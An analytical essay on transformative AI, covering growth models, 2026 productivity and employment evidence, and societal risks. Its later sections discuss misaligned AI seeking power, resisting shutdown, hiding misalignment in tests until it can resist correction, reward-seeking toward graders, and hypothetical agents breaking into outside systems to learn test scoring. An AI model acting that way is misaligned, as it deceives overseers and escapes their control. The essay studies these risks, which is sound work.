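Another way to set a threshold is by the share of human work that AI could do. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that existing technology could feasibly automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI expected all this sooner than the other respondents did.

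Karnofsky's jobs condition sets a lower bar, at more than half of the world's wages. On the survey's median forecasts, AI would pass the halfway mark between 2023 and 2028, though those forecasts are for a share of tasks, not wages. All of these thresholds concern ability, so AI systems would meet them even if nobody had yet put them to work.

In economists' models of automation, going from 90% to 99% can matter more than all the progress up to 90%.

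### Why replacing workers could speed up growth

In an ordinary economy, machines need people to run them, so a bakery gains little from a tenth oven if nobody is free to use it. Growth therefore depends on making workers more productive, which rich countries have managed at about 2% a year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) ask what happens if machines can do the workers' jobs too. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. Such AI would be radically transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms.

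The simplest case is perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

In the equation Y = AK + BL, Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. Because machines no longer need workers, each extra machine adds as much output as the last. If machines produce half their own value each year, and people reinvest 70% of that while 5% of the stock wears out, the stock grows by 30% a year without any new invention. If A also keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating.

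Suppose machines initially produce 40 units of output and workers 60. Machine output grows by 30% a year and workers' output by 2%. After ten years, machines produce 551 units and workers 73. The economy is about six times as large, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 12%, even though workers earn more than before. Higher wages aren't guaranteed. Trammell and Korinek show that wages could rise quickly if people and machines remain imperfect substitutes, or fall if robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the equipment that makes workers productive.

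Natural resources would slow this process, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. In their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. With progress of 1% a year and a land share of 5%, the economy grows 20% a year, which is Cotra's threshold. If only a third of income went to machines, as it does now, and the number of workers stayed fixed, the economy would grow 1.5% a year with the same progress.

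### Why automating research is less certain to

AI could also speed up growth by producing ideas. Davidson describes a loop that ran for most of history: more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, more output would pay for more of them, which would restart the loop.

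Whether the loop leads to explosive growth depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate for the whole economy which implies that every 1% advance in technology requires about 3% more research effort to keep progress at the same speed. But a 1% advance makes the economy only about 1% richer, which pays for only about 1% more automated research, so on these numbers the loop fades. Automating research alone would raise long-run growth per person only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

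Two things could change that result. The first is a temporary surge. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months, so five more years at the same pace would multiply it by 64. The second is that research produces much faster progress in some fields than on average. In semiconductors, a 1% advance has required only about 0.2% more effort, and estimates for AI software also suggest that the loop could sustain itself.

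Even then, factors other than the number of researchers might limit research. Some experiments must be done in sequence, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider automated production a more reliable route to rapid growth, although automated research could make automated production possible sooner by designing the machines.

### Tasks that resist automation

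A laboratory that can design a thousand drugs a day but test only ten a year is limited by its testing. Economists call the slow step a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks and machines can do half of them. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, meaning that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. With that value, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives 2 units of output from one unit of capital and one of labour. Doubling the capital raises output to 2.67. Unlimited capital raises it only to 4, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks.

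Automating more tasks raises the ceiling because the same workers can concentrate on the remaining tasks. The ceiling is 100 units with 90% of tasks automated and 10,000 with 99%, and there is no ceiling at 100%. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, although an economy would need vast amounts of capital to get near the higher ceilings.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

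Their model projects that if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. Weak links keep growth slow even though the model already includes the automation of research, and growth explodes only once the last of them are gone.

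The disagreement is therefore mostly about how complete automation will be. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any new task. Whether someone finds 30% growth believable depends on whether they expect that to happen soon or expect some tasks to keep needing people.

### Output and use in late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Productivity might have grown more slowly without AI, but AI isn't needed to explain the figure.

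The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres for AI had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money went on imports, which don't count towards American output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure measures AI's effect on productivity, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

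Gains should appear first in software, where the weak links are easy to see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release, and nothing else got faster, coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by about 30%. The actual share may be different, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and test it.

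Use of AI, however, had spread extremely fast. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for its chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. These figures don't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as someone who has reorganised a business around it.

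### What the mathematical results show

The evidence of what AI can do is much more dramatic. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

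These results make it hard to argue that AI can only assist with research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) used mathematics to illustrate a weak link, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the months that followed, AI took over much of the work between choosing a problem and having a proof.

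People still played a part. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here because carrying out a human idea is a smaller step towards automated research than coming up with the idea.

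Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because it needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and a computer can check the result, whereas a new battery has to survive years of charging and a new drug has to go through trials. Proofs also add almost nothing to GDP directly. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can do some of the hardest thinking in research, but weaker evidence that it can speed up technology as a whole.

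### Do the figures understate AI's effect?

There is good historical reason to expect a delay, since steam and electricity both took decades to have their main effect on growth. A general purpose technology has a large effect only after people have improved it and invented the things that go with it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories. Firms also pay for new equipment and training before they see the benefits, so productivity can look disappointing while the most important changes are under way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on information technology that people already have.

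Korinek and colleagues note that GDP largely leaves out the value of AI used at home. A parent who gets free help with a tax form or a child's homework saves time and perhaps money, but GDP doesn't rise, and it could fall if the parent would otherwise have paid someone. AI has more than a billion users, so the total value left out of GDP could be considerable.

The figures may also be too early to show a large change. Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects on the labour market so far could mean either that AI's effects will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just begun. Trammell and Korinek add that if automated research sets off the change, there would be little sign of it in economic data beforehand. This is a fair warning against complacency, but the muted effects so far are not evidence that a larger change is coming.

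The history of computers supports the view that the growth figures are roughly right. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, and American growth stayed at about 2%. Weak links, the tasks that computers did not speed up, explain this without assuming that the figures miss some output.

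The software evidence supports the same conclusion. Releases and downloads rose far less than coding did, and the usual complaints about GDP don't apply to them because they aren't GDP statistics. Unmeasured benefits also couldn't plausibly close the gap to the radical level. To turn growth of about 2% into 20%, statisticians would have to be missing new output worth some 18% of the economy every year. But they could easily be missing a productivity bonus the size of steam's, which was less than half a percentage point.

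### Potential and actual change at each level

AI had the potential for narrow transformation well before 2026. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the surveillance and weapons technology of 2021 could be enough. Research mathematics may be the first field in which such a change has happened. Mathematicians everywhere now know that AI can settle problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and no university or other group could undo that knowledge by banning AI. It is debatable whether mathematics is a large enough part of society to count, since the definition's examples are warfare and education.

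AI very probably has the potential for change on the scale of electricity too. It is useful in many kinds of work, a large part of the world's population already uses it, and even in the modest scenario for 2030 its contribution to growth is similar to steam's. But the change had not clearly occurred by late 2026. There was no unmistakable gain in productivity, and most schools, hospitals and offices could still have gone back to working without AI, with some disruption. It is fair to call the change "under way", as long as that doesn't imply the outcome is certain.

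Radical change had not occurred by late 2026. The economy was growing at a familiar pace, and Trammell and Korinek, reviewing data up to 2025, found no sign that machines had become a general substitute for workers. The potential for radical change is harder to judge. The mathematical results make such potential considerably more plausible for AI as a field than it was when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote. But nobody had shown that the particular systems of late 2026 could do the physical part of research or most of the world's paid work. A result of similar importance in medicine or materials, where somebody has to run the experiments, would be better evidence that they could than another theorem.

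## What risks arise before AI becomes radically transformative?

AI that changed society only as much as electricity did could still cause a catastrophe, according to the 2019 draft of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper. They wrote that severe cases of transformative AI might bring catastrophic or even existential risks, especially if AI worsened the dangers from biotechnology or nuclear weapons. They left this passage out of the published version, which warns only in general terms of severe consequences.

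The draft also calls work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, "not relevant" to such cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that solving problems of strategy and coordination would matter much more. For example, a surveillance system that picks out every protester in a crowd for the secret police does what its users intend, so better alignment wouldn't help the protesters. But "not relevant" is too strong, because developers use methods that came largely from alignment research to train chatbots to refuse to help make biological weapons. These refusals can make an attack harder, though they can't stop a government from training its own model without them.

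### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, people who wrote about the risks of AI usually divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, for example to send fraudulent messages automatically. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out structural risk, the harm a technology can do by changing the incentives people face.

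The European railways before the First World War are an example of structural risk. On one prominent interpretation, armies relied on interlocking train timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn a crisis into a war, even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. A danger probably has structural causes if changing one person's behaviour would have left it about the same.

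The categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Whittlestone co-wrote, notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It is therefore more useful to ask how misuse, accidents and incentives contribute to each risk than to assign every risk to a single category.

Using AI for a criminal cyberattack is misuse, but AI can also make such attacks more common by changing which ones are worth trying. When an attempt costs almost nothing, a criminal can try thousands of small firms instead of one rich target, and arresting one gang doesn't make these attacks less worthwhile for others.

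Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many people worry AI will help attackers more than defenders. If it does, each state would have more reason to break into its rivals' networks before they break into its own, and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

Biological and chemical weapons are more worrying because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether drug-discovery AI could help create toxic agents similar to the nerve agent VX. A model that helps chemists avoid poisonous molecules by predicting which ones are toxic could also help a terrorist find them. The terrorist would still have to make the substance and spread it.

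### Surveillance and authoritarian rule

Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this restrains a government. If the government does too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, the security forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders, such as one to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

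AI could weaken both restraints. A government could use autonomous drones, which have no relatives in the crowd, and software that searches millions of messages for signs of a planned protest. It would then need fewer officers and could act before the crowd gathers. Surveillance also affects people whom the police never question. Kasirzadeh cites research on people who changed their behaviour because they believed someone might be watching, whether or not anyone was. She also describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance and the government responds with more surveillance.

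In this way, a regime could become very hard for the public to remove. A particular ruler could still be overthrown, since a general or minister who gained control of the system could use it against the ruler. The result might be a series of dictators, with the public never getting another chance to choose its leaders.

### Nuclear deterrence and autonomous weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons, for instance on submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could undermine it by processing enough data to track weapons that used to be safe.

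AI could make war more likely even if neither side wants one and no autonomous weapons are involved. Suppose two rival states are in a crisis, and one begins to fear that the other can use AI to find its submarines. It then has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. The other state can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first.

The technical part of this scenario is the most doubtful. If an enemy finds nine of a state's ten submarines at sea, the tenth can still retaliate, so an attacker would need to find almost all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. But a government could act on the fear that its submarines are exposed, even without proof.

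The speed of autonomous weapons adds to the pressure to adopt them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said he expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage "because they're operating at machine speed." Two countries with this policy could still both adopt the weapons if each believed the other had already started. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments would then find it very hard to reverse course, because a country that removed AI from its forces would be weaker than its rivals. Rivals can avoid this by jointly holding back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have done so before, for example in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

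### Job loss

The danger from job loss depends heavily on its speed. If 5% of accountants retire or change careers each year and AI reduces the need for accountants by 3% a year, firms can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. If AI reduces the need by 15% a year, firms have to dismiss people, who all look for new work at the same time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that entrepreneurs, who found new uses for workers after earlier waves of automation, may not have time to do so if AI spreads quickly.

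The most detailed evidence so far resembles the slower case. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, then compares employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three.

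Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It came mainly from reduced hiring, not dismissals, and older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

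Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these figures don't establish what AI caused. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

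According to a 2026 policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that results vary across the wider literature, which uses different data and methods.

The payroll data show no mass unemployment from AI up to June 2026. Together with the British findings, they make it fairly likely that AI had begun to hinder young people from starting a career, but they don't prove it. If AI is the cause, the damage could grow, because today's beginners are the experienced workers of 2040. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related trap, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, and so become more dependent on AI.

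### Concentration of economic power

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopoly as another structural risk. Training a large AI model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the company with the most users can spread that cost over the most people. It can then charge less or spend more on the next model, and smaller rivals struggle to keep up.

AI could also shift power from workers to owners. A strike at a port is effective because ships can't unload without dockers. If machines can unload them, the dockers lose their wages and their leverage over the owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that concentrated wealth could then become concentrated political power, letting its holders shape the rules in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent because it spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

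Governments can tax these gains and break up monopolies, as long as they act before the companies become too powerful to regulate. The risk is greatest where a government depends on the same few companies for its tax revenue, weapons and administrative systems, because it could not function without the firms it was trying to regulate.

### Could smaller harms add up to a collapse?

Most of these harms are survivable one at a time, but Kasirzadeh argues that together they might not be. She contrasts the usual picture of existential risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

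Her argument has four steps. First, various AI systems cause local harm. Second, the harm spreads because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. Third, the effects make each other worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them. Finally, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes it to collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't organise a joint response because they are dealing with crises at home and failing infrastructure. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

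It is much easier to see how such a crisis could spread than why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse would be global, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. To count as existential, the collapse would have to destroy something that survivors couldn't rebuild even over centuries.

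Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the third step. He argues that Kasirzadeh includes feedback that worsens the harm but not feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition, strikes and new laws. This is slightly unfair, because she allows for temporary recoveries, though she says little about why they wouldn't last. Resistance might not prevent a collapse anyway. Riots are part of the disaster in her scenario, and Jedlička expects that AI could provoke serious conflict between its supporters and opponents.

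Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that the theory is too complicated to make predictions. She says the complexity is realistic, and proposes that regulators in different sectors share data and watch for signs that harms are combining, as financial regulators do for banks. Such monitoring would be useful even if an existential collapse is very unlikely, since a temporary global blackout would also be a serious harm. However, she acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to identify the warning signs reliably.

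### Could people lose influence without a collapse?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups it with accumulative risk as a single pathway, but their outcomes differ. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends with blackouts and war, while gradual disempowerment could happen during an economic boom, with electricity and goods still available.

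The argument rests on six claims:

- Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
- People keep them that way on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
- If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
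- Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their profits to change the law.
- If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to control resources or influence what happens.

None of this requires an AI system to seek power. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have, and a government automates its offices to save money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that the process could start before AI works alone. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without it, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

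The best historical evidence for the argument comes from states funded by oil revenue. Their governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Paying everyone a basic income would solve poverty but could further weaken citizens' influence over the government, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

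Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in how society develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or housing because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that if people lose their jobs, humanity will lose control. Labour receives about 60% of American income, and the rest goes to owners, who are also human. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay published as rough notes, argues that if AI earns no wages, all income will go to people who own capital. A small group would then have enormous power, but humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost it. The essay's guess is that a future in which every human loses power, even though technical alignment has been solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of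 power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They cite the argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when the economy is changing fast, as England's landed aristocrats found when industrial entrepreneurs overtook them. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example shows that today's owners might lose their position, not that AI systems would take it. A better reply is that owners might let AI make so many decisions, so quickly, that they no longer understood what their companies were doing. The essay's author doubts this would happen to people with honest and highly capable AI advisers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how trustworthy such advisers would be, so alignment is much more relevant than the 2019 draft suggested.

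The difference between the two outcomes may not matter much to most people. A nurse who has lost her job and has no influence over the government is hardly better off because 500 billionaires still have influence. The objection is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would affect everyone, but it could still affect almost everyone.

Writers also disagree about whether people would have time to respond. The essay argues that if a problem develops slowly, people can study it and use AI to help solve it, so most of the work can wait. Jedlička adds that people have often resisted disruptive technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand protection from AI. He also expects countries to follow different paths, since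 the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies.

These are strong reasons to doubt that everyone in the world would lose influence in the same way. But Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and resistance works only while people can still apply pressure. Workers can strike as long as employers need them, and protesters can win over soldiers as long as armies consist of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to regain it. Waiting is therefore safe only if people notice the problem before they lose the means to fix it, and they may not if automated policing arrives before most job losses.

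### Do these outcomes belong to the first stage?

The levels depend on potential, so AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, such as the permanent end of civilisation, is strictly radically transformative rather than merely transformative, however modest its abilities. The 2019 draft seems to acknowledge this difficulty and suggests studying how systems that people would normally call transformative could contribute to radical change by interacting with other dangers.

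Kasirzadeh's scenario fits the first stage better than gradual disempowerment does. It needs no superintelligence, and much of its technology extends what existed in 2026, so its causes belong to the first stage even though its ending doesn't. Gradual disempowerment depends on more advanced AI. In its final form, AI has taken over nearly all human work, which matches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of radically transformative AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction, but he expects this after AGI exists.

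The early steps toward both dangers could still come much sooner. A government can automate its police while most people still have jobs, and firms can stop training beginners decades before machines can replace experts. It makes sense to assign a risk to the stage at which people can still prevent it, so both belong at least partly to the first stage.

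## What risks are tied to radically transformative AI?

Four arguments account for most of the concern about AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People could lose control of AI systems, a small group could use AI to seize power, one set of values could become permanent, or technology could advance faster than governments can respond. Gradual disempowerment would also reach its final form at this stage. The four arguments depend on different features of the stage, and some would hold even if AI had not already changed society.

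### Losing control of AI systems

In the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined and has an incentive to take over the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version that relies less on a sudden leap or a single dominant system. It has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

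1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
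4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will leave nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

There is reason to expect AI systems to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to earn as much as it can from investments. The system will earn nothing if someone switches it off, and more if it controls more money and computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, though nobody gave it either goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong goal would work against the people trying to contain it.

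Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the first figure highly unstable. The estimate depends on six premises all being true, so small changes in confidence in each one can double the result. If each premise has a 60% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is about 5%. At 68% each, it is about 10%. Someone can therefore find every premise more likely than not and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

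Some writers compare humanity facing advanced AI to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith considers this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. The main objection is that people will design these AI systems. They choose how to train a system and can test it and withdraw it if it misbehaves, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

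Testing an AI system helps only if it behaves in the test as it will later. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. A manufacturer can recall a car when a fault appears, but a misaligned AI system that understood its situation could hide its misalignment by behaving well until it was able to resist correction. By then, it might have made many copies of itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some people to give AI harmful goals on purpose, as the creators of ChaosGPT did shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

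This reply makes premise 3 plausible, but how plausible depends on whether researchers can learn to check a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. The argument depends on how capable AI is, and none of its premises requires AI to have changed the economy or daily life.

### What AI misbehaviour in 2026 shows

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can teach a system behaviour other than what its developers intended. In one case, an agent playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

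A language model could similarly learn to please its grader instead of doing what its developers want, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two aims by training models on invented documents about what the grader rewards. The models came to believe that the grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. In some experiments, the conflict was between completing a task and being honest. The researchers then measured how often each model did what the grader supposedly rewarded.

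They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This supports part of premise 3 by showing that ordinary training can give a model an aim its developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about models that have had safety training.

Wanting to please a grader is also very different from seeking power over people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a system that wants a high reward on its current task. Such a system would have little reason to spend years preparing a takeover. However, *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a system that cared about its scores on all future tasks would have a reason to protect its ability to earn them.

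Premise 4 involves more serious behaviour. Suppose that hundreds of AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's computers to learn how the test was scored. They would have gained unauthorised access as a means to another goal. But their assigned task would already have involved hacking, and they would have wanted information about a test, not lasting control over anyone. Such an incident would show that AI agents can ignore their limits in large numbers, but not that far stronger agents would try to disempower humanity.

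The frequency of misbehaviour in tests is also not a reliable measure of its frequency in ordinary use. Anthropic advises caution about the rates in one of its own audits, because the researchers were looking for interesting failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were testing. Tests can also understate misbehaviour, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats a similar ability as a precondition of the argument it reviews, which requires some systems to know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use.

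Good behaviour from a system too weak to take over the world doesn't show that it wouldn't do so if it could. The system may have good goals, or it may behave well only because bad behaviour wouldn't get it anywhere. Evidence from 2026 can therefore support parts of Carlsmith's argument, but it can't rule out a takeover.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways this could happen, so the true probability can't be higher than for the first. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the exact percentages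 don't mean much.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

AI could also be dangerous because it does exactly what its controllers want. The argument that a small group could use it to seize power goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to take over a state and keep it needs soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems could take over most of their work.
3. A small group could gain control of those systems.
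4. The group could then seize and hold power without much support from anyone else.

The main concern here is the replacement of human labour, particularly of people who might refuse orders. If a general orders 100,000 soldiers to attack their own parliament, each of them has to decide whether to obey. If the soldiers are machines all running the same software, the only decision that matters is made by the person who controls the software, and that person has probably already made it.

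MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways a group could gain that control. A president could use an automated army to stay in office. Employees of the company that built the army could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign government could hack that software. A leading AI company might build its own force if robots could make more robots quickly enough.

One objection is that a group attempting this would face courts, rival parties, other companies and foreign governments with capable AI of their own, so AI might leave the balance of power much as it was. Today's armies are also powerful, but most don't overthrow their governments.

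MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a small lead could become a large one if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the leading company is one year ahead of its nearest rival, and both follow the same path. If capability doubles in a year, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If capability grows eightfold in a later year, the same one-year lead makes it eight times as capable.

This is a good reason to worry about rivalry between companies or countries, though a lead in software has to become a lead in factories and weapons before it can defeat an army. Nuclear weapons would also help a weaker country deter a stronger one. Within a single country, the objection is weaker. The government already controls the only army, and excellent AI advisers wouldn't help opposition politicians much if the government also had all the armed robots.

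An attempt to use AI to stage a coup could lead to loss of control, even though the two risks seem to need opposite assumptions about whether AI will obey. People planning a coup would have to give AI systems a great deal of power, and they couldn't ask many other people to check those systems without exposing the plot. If the AI only appeared to be loyal, it would be in an excellent position to take power for itself.

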